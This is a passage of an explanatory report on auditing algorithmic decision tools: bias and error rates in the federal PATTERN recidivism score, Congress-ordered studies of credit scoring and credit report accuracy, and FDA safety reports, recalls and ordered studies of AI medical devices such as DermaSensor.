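| At medium or high risk before release | 38% | 59% |
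| Of those who did not reoffend, share at medium or high risk (false positive rate) | 19% | 41% |
| Of those who reoffended, share at minimum or low risk (false negative rate) | 37% | 23% |
| Of those at medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 72% | 66% |

The consultants put more weight on differential prediction, which means people with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their group. If half of the white men with a score of 40 reoffend but only 43 percent of the Black men with that score do, the score overpredicts Black men's risk relative to white men's.

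In the August 2024 review, Black men were on average 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score. The gap has grown since fiscal 2014 and 2015, when it was 0.5 points among men released in those years and not statistically significant. It was 2.1 points for men released in 2016 and 3.0 for those released in 2017. The gap for Black women was 7.9 points in 2019, up from 6.9 a year earlier.

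PATTERN also overpredicted general reoffending for Hispanic men, by 4.3 points, but underpredicted it for Native American men by 12.5. One possible reason for the underprediction is that tribal reservations reportedly did not have to submit arrests to the national system until recently, so some criminal records may be incomplete. The result for Black men was reversed on the violent scale, where they were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence.

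### Why no score can be fair in every sense

This kind of dispute became well known through COMPAS, a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used when deciding whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) called the score biased against Black people. According to the National Institute of Justice, the article relied on differences in false positive rates, and other researchers replied that Black and white people with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true, because when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration.

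Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B do. Suppose also that a score labels people "high risk" equally well in both groups. In each group, it gives that label to 70 percent of those who reoffend, and 70 percent of the people it labels go on to reoffend.

- In group A, it labels 50 people. Of these, 35 reoffend and 15 do not. Since 50 people in the group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30 percent.
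- In group B, it labels 20 people. Of these, 14 reoffend and 6 do not. Since 80 people do not reoffend, the rate is 6 ÷ 80, or 7.5 percent.

In general, let *b* be the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), *m* the false negative rate, and *v* the share of labelled people who reoffend. Then

false positive rate = *b* × (1 − *m*) × ((1 − *v*) ÷ *v*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

The score correctly labels a share *b* × (1 − *m*) of the group. For each person it labels correctly, it wrongly labels (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* others. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − *b* gives the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend that the score wrongly labels. If *b* differs between two groups, *m*, *v* and the false positive rate can't all be the same for both groups.

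Under the formula, if Black men had the same *m* and *v* as white men but kept their own base rate of 50 percent, their false positive rate would be about 25 percent, compared with 19 percent for white men. Their actual rate is 41 percent, so base rates alone explain only part of PATTERN's gap. Much of the rest arises because more Black men score above the line, partly because they are younger on average and have longer criminal records. As a result, the line catches more of the Black men who reoffend (77 percent, against 63 percent of white men who reoffend), but also more of those who don't.

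So a gap in false positive rates is weak evidence of bias by itself. The overprediction is harder to excuse, because the mathematics only prevents a score from being fair in both senses at once, and PATTERN's general scale for men currently isn't fair in either.

Among women, a higher rate of reoffending can't explain the racial difference in risk ratings. Black women reoffended less often than white women (27 percent against 34 percent), but PATTERN placed a slightly larger share of them at medium or high risk (21 percent against 20 percent).

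### Arrests and reoffending

In all these results, reoffending means a new arrest or a return to custody. Marissa Gerchick and Brandon Buskey of the ACLU object to this measure in a statement in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022). They argue that arrests reflect where and whom the police choose to police, that many arrests never lead to a conviction, and that people on supervision after release often go back to prison for breaking its conditions. They want the score to predict new convictions instead.

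This objection probably strengthens the finding on general reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, the data overstate Black men's reoffending relative to white men's. PATTERN overpredicts even that inflated figure, so the true overprediction would be larger than 6.6 points. By the same reasoning, the opposite result on the violent scale could be partly or wholly an artefact of policing. The National Institute of Justice notes that changes in each group's arrest rates may have influenced the gap's growth, so that growth is less certain than the gap itself.

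Convictions are also an imperfect measure, because they miss crimes that prosecutors could not prove or chose not to pursue, as well as cases that outlast the follow-up period. But if the overprediction appeared with both measures, it would be hard to attribute to the data.

### What the department changed

In April 2022, the Attorney General raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on both general scales. For women, medium risk now begins at 39 points instead of 35. The change was meant to make more people eligible for the extra credit and to reduce racial disparities in who gets it.

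A comparison with the December 2021 review, which used the old lines, gives a rough idea of the effect. Among men released in fiscal 2017, the false positive rate was 50 percent for Black men and 24 percent for white men. Under the new lines, the rates for men released in 2019 were 41 and 19 percent. A smaller share of men who would not reoffend now miss out on credit, but the rate for Black men is still about twice that for white men. The new lines also missed more reoffenders. The share of reoffenders who had been rated minimum or low risk rose from 14 to 23 percent among Black men and from 28 to 37 percent among white men. Some of these differences may come from comparing different years.

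Moving the cutoff does not correct the overprediction, because people keep the same scores. The National Institute of Justice reports that the department acknowledged this when it made the change. In the August 2024 review, the agency still called differential prediction its "leading concern".

By 2021, the consultants had tried to reduce the differences by finding the item that contributed most to them, adjusting its points, and repeating the process. This helped in some comparisons, but with five racial and ethnic groups, a change that corrects the score for one can make it worse for another. Separate scales for each group would probably predict better, but using race this way could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

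The department has also looked into the ACLU's proposal. In September 2023, the bureau announced that it would work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction. A year later, the agency did not know when the data would be ready or whether PATTERN could use them.

### Late reviews, and a state law on pretrial scores

The reviews came out in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, rather than every year. In January 2026, the August 2024 review was still the latest PATTERN review on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' public list, *AG Reports on FSA*, and no later one appears to have come out since.

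The missing review would be the most interesting so far because it could begin to test the score in actual use. It was supposed to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, some of whom had received PATTERN scores, and possibly extra credit, while still in prison. The pandemic would make the results harder to interpret. The three-year follow-up for this group ended in September 2023.

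In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office for the First Step Act. The office's duties include managing time credits and monitoring compliance with the law, but the announcement mentions neither PATTERN nor the yearly review.

California's SB 36, a 2019 law, requires less frequent testing of the scores that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Local pretrial agencies that use such a score must validate it at least every three years, check it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and publish the results.

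Pretrial scores are harder to validate than PATTERN. Nearly everyone leaves federal prison eventually, so researchers can check nearly every PATTERN score against what happened after release. A defendant held in jail until trial cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so there is no outcome to check. People with the highest scores are the most likely to be held, so outcome data are scarcest for the group in which a wrong score does the most harm.

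## The studies of credit scoring that Congress ordered

Credit scores have the same gap in outcome data as pretrial scores, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. But outcome data are plentiful for people who do borrow. Lenders report loans and payments to three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), and scoring companies use each person's record to calculate a number that predicts whether they will fall behind on payments.

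Two sections of the US *Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* required studies of this system. Section 215 required the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study how credit scores affect different groups of people. The Board studied their effects in lending, and the FTC studied their effects in insurance. Section 319 required the FTC to study how accurate credit records are.

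### How the Federal Reserve got data on race

US law generally forbids lenders to ask about race, except on mortgage applications, and the only personal characteristic in most credit records is a date of birth. Most lenders had therefore never asked borrowers their race, whereas in New York's hiring audits, race is missing for applicants who choose not to give it.

The Federal Reserve Board got around this with Social Security records. People who apply for a Social Security card must state their sex and date of birth, and most also state their race. The linking worked like this:

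1. TransUnion gave the Board the credit records of 301,536 randomly chosen people as of June 2003, without names. It included two commercial credit scores, the TransRisk Score and the VantageScore, for everyone who had them.
2. TransUnion sent these people's names and Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration, but no credit data.
3. The Social Security Administration sent the Board each person's race, sex, age and birthplace, again without names. TransUnion saw none of this.
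4. TransUnion updated the credit records as of December 2004, which showed the Board who had fallen seriously behind in the 18 months between.

The match succeeded for almost 80 percent of the sample and for 90 percent of those with a credit score. Before 1981 the application form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other" as choices for race, so the Board's economists had to estimate which of the earlier applicants would have called themselves Hispanic, Asian or Native American.

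### Scores and repayment by group

The economists converted the scores to ranks from 1 to 100, with 50 in the middle. On the TransRisk Score, the average was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. It was 34.3 for people under 30 and 68.1 for people 62 or older. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood reduced the gap between white and Black people by more than half, and the gap between white and Hispanic people by about three quarters.

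These gaps alone do not show that the scores are wrong, so the economists compared the scores with how borrowers repaid their debts. In every group, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind. But Black borrowers fell behind more often than other borrowers with the same score, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did so less often. The scores therefore underpredicted Black borrowers' risk, whereas the reviews of PATTERN found that its score for general reoffending overpredicted Black men's risk.

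The Board could not explain the difference in repayment. Loan types and interest rates accounted for almost none of it, and the Board had no data on individuals' wealth or job histories. Black borrowers also paid higher interest rates than white borrowers with similar scores. Differences in loan type, lender, amount and location explained only part of that gap.

The result for recent immigrants was easier to act on. Their US credit histories are short, so their credit records resemble those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably. The Board suggested adding payments of rent and other regular bills to the records, along with credit histories from immigrants' home countries.

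### Testing whether a variable stands in for race

A credit score is not allowed to use race, but it could use something that stands in for race. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 10 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B default. Suppose also that 200 people in group A and 600 in group B have a loan from a finance company, and that within each group, people with these loans default at the same rate as people without them.

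| Invented example | Default rate with such a loan | Default rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 10% |
| Group B | 30% | 30% |
| Both groups together | 25% | 17% |

A model built on everyone would lower people's scores for having the loan, even though the loan only indicates which group they probably belong to. A model built on group A alone would give the loan no weight. So one can look for stand-ins for group membership by building the same model twice, once on everyone and once on a single group, and comparing the results.

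Some members of the public had asked the Board to audit the models that lenders used. The Board decided this was not feasible because it would have needed names and Social Security numbers to find out people's race, and model developers generally work with data stripped of both. Its economists instead built their own model, following industry practice as closely as they could. The model used 19 of the 312 variables that TransUnion supplied and predicted about as well as commercial scores.

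They then re-estimated the model using only non-Hispanic white people, and again using everyone, with race added as a separate variable. Scores barely changed either time, so none of the 19 variables was a proxy for race to any important degree. Critics had especially suspected variables about finance company loans, but adding more of these had essentially no effect on any group's average score.

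The result for age was different because the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for age, though it also predicted repayment independently of age. When the economists re-estimated the model using only people aged 40 or older, scores rose for older people and fell for people under 30 and recent immigrants. The original model had therefore slightly favoured the young. The Board noted that a lender could remove this effect by using the new weights, which would reduce accuracy less than dropping the variable would.

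The headline of PropertyCasualty360's *Fed finds no race bias in credit scoring* (2007) goes further than the evidence. The test for stand-ins covered a model that no lender used, and the sample was too small for the economists to test the model on people whose data they had not used to build it. The test also can't detect unfairness that is already in the records. If discrimination pushes some people into expensive loans and they then miss payments, their scores will fall because of the missed payments, which do predict default.

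The study also came too late to answer Congress's question about how scoring had changed access to credit. The Board wrote that the ideal method would have been to compare access before and after scoring was introduced, but scoring had been widespread for decades. The Board could say only that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get.

The findings on repayment are stronger because they compare two named commercial scores with how borrowers repaid. But they cover only 18 months, during a fairly good economy.

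### Checking credit reports with the people they describe

A sound formula still gives the wrong score if the record is wrong, and researchers can find only some errors by looking at the records. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) describes two earlier studies in which the Board's economists looked for errors this way. They found that the credit limit was missing for about a third of open revolving accounts, such as credit cards, in 1999 and for 14 percent in 2003. But an account listed in the wrong person's file can look normal to a researcher, although that person can usually spot it.

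Existing estimates of errors in credit reports differed widely. A consumer group had reported mistakes, including harmless ones, in 79 percent of reports. An industry study suggested that only 0.24 percent of rejected applicants had been refused because of errors, but it counted only people who had asked for their report and disputed it.

For its own study, the FTC drew a random sample from the three bureaus' databases and mailed 28,549 invitations. It offered $25 to people with above-average scores and $75 to those with below-average scores, who were less likely to reply. The 1,001 people who provided usable data each went through up to three credit reports on the phone with a trained researcher.

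If a participant found a mistake that could affect the score, such as a late payment that never happened, the researcher prepared a letter disputing it. The law then requires the bureau to check with the company that supplied the information, generally within 30 days, and to correct or delete whatever it cannot verify. The researchers waited at least eight weeks before obtaining new reports.

Scores also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new credit card bill. To isolate the effect of errors, the scoring company FICO saved a copy of each original report, made only the corrections that the bureau had accepted in that copy, and recalculated the score.

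| Result | People (of 1,001) | Credit reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed something that could affect the score | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| A bureau changed the report | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| The score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| The score rose enough for a better risk tier on car loans | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

Lenders use risk tiers to set interest rates, so the last row shows the errors most likely to have cost people money. For more than half of the 129 people, the largest change in score was under 20 points on a scale from 300 to 850, but the scores on 32 reports rose by 50 points or more.

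The CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, described the study as finding that "just" five percent of consumers had errors that could make them pay more. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described the same share to a Senate subcommittee as one in 20 people. About 200 million Americans had credit records, so if the sample was representative, roughly 10 million of them had such errors.

### What counts as an error

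In 2011 the consulting group PERC published a similar study, funded by the CDIA. PERC pointed out that a change to a report does not prove that the report was wrong. The FTC acknowledged this problem in its own study, since some lenders change disputed data automatically or no longer have the records to confirm them. The share of people with errors falls from 21 to 9.7 percent under the FTC's strictest definition, which counts only people for whom the bureaus changed every disputed item.

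The method can also miss real errors, because a lender may wrongly insist that its data are correct. If every complaint had been justified, 363 reports, rather than 211, would have had a different score. Because people mostly disputed information that hurt them, the study provides little evidence about errors that made someone look like a better risk.

PERC's results also show how much the procedure matters. Its participants saw possible errors in 19.2 percent of reports, almost the same share as in the FTC study. But they reviewed the reports without a researcher's help and disputed only 12.7 percent of them. Only 0.51 percent of reports moved to a different risk tier, compared with 2.2 percent in the FTC study, though the studies defined the tiers differently, which may explain part of the gap. Still, counting only the disputes that people file without help would probably miss many errors.

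After the 2012 study, 165 participants still had at least one disputed item that the bureaus had left unchanged. The FTC surveyed 121 of them for its final report in 2015. Of these, 37 now accepted that the information was right, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to drop their disputes. Nobody independent had examined their evidence, so the true error rate remains uncertain. The FTC also checked whether negative information came back after a bureau had removed it, and found that this had happened to only two people, about 1 percent of those whose reports had changed.

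### What the agencies could do, and how long it took

Both studies needed data that no company had. The Social Security Administration supplied information on race partly because the Federal Reserve Board is a federal agency. The FTC could invite people from all three bureaus' databases and look at all their reports, so it was not limited to one company's customers or to people who had complained. Congress had also set the questions, so the industry could not choose easier ones.

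The agencies still depended on the industry's help. The FTC thanked the bureaus for voluntarily supplying its sample, and the research team it hired included FICO, although the FTC's own economists analysed the data. The FTC's main results also combine the three bureaus, so they don't show whether one made more errors than the others.

The biggest reason to doubt the FTC's figures is that only 3.9 percent of the people who received an invitation took part. With 1,001 participants, chance could move the 5.2 percent figure by about 1.4 points either way, but differences between participants and everyone else could distort it more. The FTC had credit data on the people who declined, so it could partly check for such differences. After adjusting for credit scores, participants and decliners had about the same number of late payments. But participants had larger loans and more than twice as many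 accounts already under dispute.

Participants were also much better educated than the US population. Less educated participants had more errors, so having too few of them would make the estimated error rate too low. People who suspected an error may have been more eager to volunteer, which would make the estimate too high. The FTC expected any bias to be modest. Its comparison supports that for credit histories in general but can't rule out that volunteers had unusually many or few errors.

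The work was also slow and laborious. Disputed reports required letters, new copies and up to two rounds of rescoring. The FTC chose its sample using VantageScores, which the bureaus provided free, because getting FICO scores for all 200,100 people on its initial list would have taken considerable time and money.

The Board took almost four years to publish its report, and the FTC took nine to produce its main results. The FTC (2010) told Congress that it had still been seeking public comments on the study's design in 2009. Its workload may have contributed to the delay, since in March 2010 it counted nine studies and about twenty rules, guidelines, forms and notices that the Act had assigned to it. Some of the delay was useful, because two pilot studies had shown that people with low scores were less likely to take part, and the FTC adjusted its invitations and payments in response.

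### What followed

The most direct benefit went to the 206 participants whose reports the bureaus changed. The studies' effect on wider policy is harder to trace. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow up* (2015) reports that in December 2014 another federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), began requiring regular accuracy reports from the major credit bureaus, which identify the companies whose data consumers dispute most often. This is a sensible response to the kind of error the FTC had found, but the article attributes it to the CFPB's general concern about accuracy.

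Other measures came too early for the study to have caused them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gained the power to supervise the larger credit bureaus in 2012, before the FTC published its main results. The enforcement cases that Mithal described to the Senate also began before those results came out. One of them ended in a $2.6 million penalty for a company that screens job applicants.

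The FTC's final report recommended that the bureaus better explain the results of disputes and continue educating consumers. Later that year, the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2015) noted that consumers may still find corrections slow, complex and perhaps ineffective. It also noted that members of Congress had introduced several bills on credit reporting.

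The Act required no accuracy studies after 2015, so the FTC's error rates describe credit reports from 2012 or earlier and can't show whether accuracy has improved since.

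## Safety reports and ordered studies of AI medical devices in the United States

The rules on adverse event reports and ordered studies of medical devices have no end date, unlike the credit studies, for which Congress set one. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the reporting system was originally meant for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

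The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 950 entries by August 2024. Most of these devices work with medical images. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 531 radiology devices among the 691 on an earlier version of the list. The others include heart monitors, a glucose meter and a machine that identifies bacteria.

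### Who must report, and when

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report adverse events to FDA, and doctors can do so voluntarily. The duty covers deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. It applies whether the cause is a technical fault, a user's mistake or bad labelling. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, but only five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

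Each entry in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of these reports, classifies the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. The entry also includes a written description and fields for the date, the place and the reporter's occupation.

On paper, this gives much better coverage than New York's hiring law, because a manufacturer can't avoid the duty by arguing that doctors give the device's output little weight. But manufacturers can report only events that someone noticed and connected with the device.

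### What 943 reports contained

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. They divided the reports into 20 types of device, and the four largest types together have 776 reports, or 82 percent. Four devices therefore can't account for more than 82 percent of the reports, which contradicts the paper's statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent.

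A Biomérieux machine that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth glucose meter that works with a phone app still account for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent. Lin and colleagues found reports for only 36 of the 691 AI devices they studied.

Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Users of their products may also find it easier to notice errors. Someone who gets a strange glucose reading can take another straight away, whereas a patient whose tumour the software missed may not find out for months. The reports therefore don't show that those two products are dangerous and the rest are safe.

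All 943 reports lack a location, 32 percent lack a date and 30 percent lack the reporter's occupation. Locations are also missing from 90 percent of reports on medical devices in general, so this is a weakness of the whole database. Dates and occupations are missing more often for AI devices than for devices in general (22 and 13 percent). Without a location, nobody can tell from the database whether a device is failing everywhere or only at one hospital with unusual equipment.

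The categories can also mislead. The 943 reports include two deaths, both of people who used the DarioHealth meter. According to the reports, one death was unrelated to the meter. The other person had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the meter was involved.

In another case, a hospital patient got a reassuring result from HeartFlow's heart analysis, but later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The case was reported as an injury, but HeartFlow traced the wrong result to one of its analysts rather than its software. That distinction is important for judging whether the algorithm works.

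Sebin and Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, note that safety reports on AI medical devices rarely distinguish problems with the AI from problems with the hardware, the data transfer or the people using it. They also cite an analysis in which 45 percent of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates, so a report that doesn't name the version may describe software no longer in use.

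Some reports are still useful. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, but according to both, it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the same fault could kill someone, so two such reports are enough to justify an investigation. The glucose meter had 275 reports, but Babic and colleagues attribute many of them to user error, such as using expired test strips.

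### An error that no single case reveals

A bigger problem is that the reporting system collects cases one at a time, while the typical failure of an algorithm appears only in the records of many patients, as Babic and colleagues explain. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. That one result doesn't show a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80 percent to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are badly wrong.

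The same is true when a device works worse for one group. For example, 8 in every 1,000 women screened might have breast cancer in both group A and group B, but software that checks their mammograms might miss 1 of the 8 in group A and 3 of the 8 in group B.

A hospital that screens 1,000 women from each group every year would expect to miss four cancers a year, one in group A and three in group B. The doctor who eventually found each cancer would see the miss as bad luck, because no screening test catches everything and the software had not crashed or shown an error message. Comparing the four cases would reveal little, because even if the software were equally good for both groups, four misses would split at least this unevenly five times in eight.

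Now suppose hospitals across the country use the software, and people report one missed cancer in every 100.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Cancers missed | 1,000 | 600 |
| Missed cancers per 1,000 women | 1 | 3 |
| Reports to FDA | 10 | 6 |

FDA would receive more reports about group A, although the software is three times as likely to miss a cancer in a woman from group B. If it had worked as well for group B as for group A, it would have missed 200 cancers in group B instead of 600.

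An ordinary study could find this by taking the scans of 20,000 women from each group and checking a year or two later who had cancer. The expected result is 20 misses in group A and 60 in group B, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 studies. The study would need a list of everyone screened, with each woman's group and later diagnosis. The duty to report adverse events produces none of these, which is why it reveals neither this gap nor drift.

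It also misses tools that are merely useless. If doctors find that software doesn't help them, they will probably ignore it, and nobody has to report this to FDA.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months about changes in the training data, in how and where people use the device, and in its performance. They also want performance figures for different patient groups. This would address the right problem, but manufacturers would need outcome data from hospitals. They concede that the mix of patients can also change without the manufacturer knowing.

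### What recalls revealed

Recalls are closer to usable findings because a recall notice names a product and a fault that somebody has to fix. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that a recall removes or corrects a product that breaks the laws FDA enforces. Manufacturers usually start recalls themselves. The device often stays on the market, since a correction can be as simple as a software fix.

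Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls, affecting 40 of the 691 devices they studied. Three quarters of the recalls involved software. One product could flip images, which might lead a doctor to treat the wrong side of the body. Another could show a different patient's scan when a doctor compared two scans, and a third could underestimate a radiation dose.

Few of the listed examples involve an algorithm that gave wrong results, though in one, software with low sensitivity delayed diagnosis. Other recalls of "AI devices" had causes unrelated to AI, including lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, a faulty tilting mechanism and a short battery life. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of how often the AI itself fails.

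Recalls also provide a rough test of the reporting system. Of the 40 recalled devices in that study, only 14 had any adverse event reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share in a later sample, with reports in MAUDE for 14 of 43 recalled devices. Of those 43, 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries.

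Someone who watched only MAUDE would have had no warning about roughly two thirds of the devices that manufacturers later had to fix. The lack of reports is partly good news, because a manufacturer that finds a fault before it endangers anyone may have nothing to report. The researchers may also have failed to match some reports to the right device.

A safety report, when one exists, is still a useful warning sign. In the data from Lin and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 39 percent of the devices with reports and 4 percent of those without.

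### Why the recall counts differ

Four teams have counted recalls of AI devices, with different results.

| Study | AI devices | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | not given | 162 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | not given |

The third row comes from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a recall that covers three devices counts three times. A few products can also make up much of a total. For example, one device accounts for 27 of the 113 recalls that Lin and colleagues found. The share of devices with at least one recall is therefore a better guide than the number of recalls,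 and the three estimates of that share are fairly close.

The gap between 43 and 60 recalled devices is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues searched for recalls three months after Ren and colleagues' data end, and their list had 47 more devices, but these differences seem too small to account for 17 more recalled devices. Some of the gap probably arose because FDA has no special code for AI devices, so each team had to match the list of AI devices to the recall records in its own way.

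### Early recalls and missing clinical studies

Lee and colleagues found that 43 percent of the 182 recall events happened within a year of the device's authorisation. But they estimated that only about 3 percent of all AI devices had a recall in their first year, and about 8 percent within five years.

The 43 percent is about twice the figure for all devices that reached the market by the same route, and Lee and colleagues think FDA's checks before release may be missing early failures. That is plausible, but the age of the devices could explain part of the difference. Many AI devices are new, and if FDA authorised a device in late 2023, any recall by November 2024 had to be early. Lee and colleagues' estimate for the first year avoids this problem because it accounts for how long each device had been on the market.

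When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

Both Lee and colleagues and Ren and colleagues asked whether manufacturers recall devices more often if nobody tested them in a clinical study first. The table shows Ren and colleagues' results. The last column gives their model's estimate of the risk of a recall within a year for one typical kind of product, a radiology device that combines software and hardware, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

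| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Modelled risk within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Unknown | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one in the raw numbers, but only about 1.3 times as likely in the model. The model's ranges for the two groups overlap almost completely.

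There are two reasons for this. The model takes other characteristics into account, and some of them matter a lot. Manufacturers recalled 12 percent of devices that combine software and hardware, but only 2 percent of software-only devices. The model is also designed to pull weak associations towards zero because, with only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 characteristics, some associations would otherwise look strong by chance.

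Lee and colleagues used a different model and found a stronger link. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7). So devices without clinical evidence probably have more recalls, but it is unclear how many more. Neither study shows that testing a device prevents recalls, because companies that pay for clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

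The number of recalls is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a device is recalled only if someone finds the fault and admits it. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Another possible explanation is that these companies have more customers and better systems for finding faults.

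University and hospital researchers did all of this work using data that FDA publishes. They could do so because the recall database covers every manufacturer, whereas the researchers who studied New York's hiring audits had to search hundreds of company websites. Babic and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can check or extend their numbers.

### Studies that FDA can order

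A study designed for the purpose can show how often a device is wrong. FDA has two main ways to order one.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a post-approval study when it approves a high-risk device or a device for a rare disease. It can also order a study under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, either when it authorises a device or later. These orders can also cover moderate-risk devices, for example if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. A study ordered under section 522 can last up to 36 months, or longer if the manufacturer agrees.

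Post-approval studies hardly matter for AI because FDA cannot order them for devices that reach the market through 510(k), a process in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues examined, 668 took this route, and only three went through the full approval process for high-risk devices. Section 522 is therefore the more important power for nearly all medical AI.

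The best overview of how these powers have worked is still a 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues* covers both kinds of study. FDA had ordered 313 post-approval studies since 2007. By February 2015, manufacturers had completed 20 percent of them, 72 percent were still under way, and the rest were inactive. Completed studies had taken about three years on average, and the longest had taken almost seven. FDA considered most of the unfinished studies to be on track.

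Most of the 392 studies that FDA had ordered under Section 522 since 2008 were no longer active. Manufacturers had combined 108 of them with other studies, for instance by examining several models of a device together. Another 236 were inactive for other reasons, such as the manufacturer no longer selling the device. If a manufacturer stops selling a dangerous implant, patients are safer, but nobody learns how dangerous it was. Of the remaining 48 studies, eight were complete and 40 were still running, many of them late.

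Slow recruitment was a common cause of delay. Before a device is released, joining a study may be the only way for a patient to get it. Afterwards, any doctor can use it, and taking part only means extra paperwork.

Nine in ten of the section 522 orders were for orthopaedic implants and devices such as surgical mesh, and most followed known safety scares. Metal hip implants had shed particles that could damage bone and tissue, and mesh had caused severe pain. Patients notice such harm, and doctors can trace it to the implant. An algorithm that misses slightly too many cancers causes no similar outcry, so FDA would be less likely to learn that it should order a study.

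FDA publishes its orders in the *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database*, which people can search by manufacturer or device.

### DermaSensor and the condition FDA set

The FDA can also attach a condition to a single device when authorising it. In January 2024 it did so for DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors who aren't dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious mole or other skin lesion. The device shines light on the skin and measures how the light scatters. An algorithm then returns either "Monitor", or "Investigate Further" with a score from 1 to 10.

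*DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery*, posted by the firm Innolitics, gives FDA's summary of the evidence on the DermaSensor device. In the main study, doctors scanned and then biopsied 1,579 lesions on 1,005 people. The device flagged 95.5 percent of the 224 lesions that turned out to be cancers or severely abnormal moles, while the primary care doctors flagged 83 percent. It also gave more false alarms than the doctors, clearing only 21 percent of the harmless lesions while they cleared 54 percent.

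Of the 1,005 participants, 976 were white and seven were Black. FDA therefore had little evidence of how well the device detects melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers it is meant to find, in people with dark skin. Under the official instructions, doctors should rely mainly on their own judgement when a patient with dark skin has a suspicious pigmented lesion. The Hospitalist reported that FDA also required the manufacturer to do further clinical testing after release in groups that the earlier studies had largely missed.

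This approach is defensible. Skin cancer is much rarer in people with dark skin, so collecting the evidence first could have delayed a useful device for years. But that rarity also makes the required study difficult.

If a study found ten melanomas in Black patients and the device flagged all ten, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a device that misses a quarter of melanomas in such patients. To rule out a miss rate above 5 percent, the study would need about 59 melanomas with no misses. In the main study, melanomas and severely abnormal moles made up one lesion in 33. Even at that rate, finding 59 would take more than 1,900 suspicious lesions, and it would take more in Black patients because their rate is lower.

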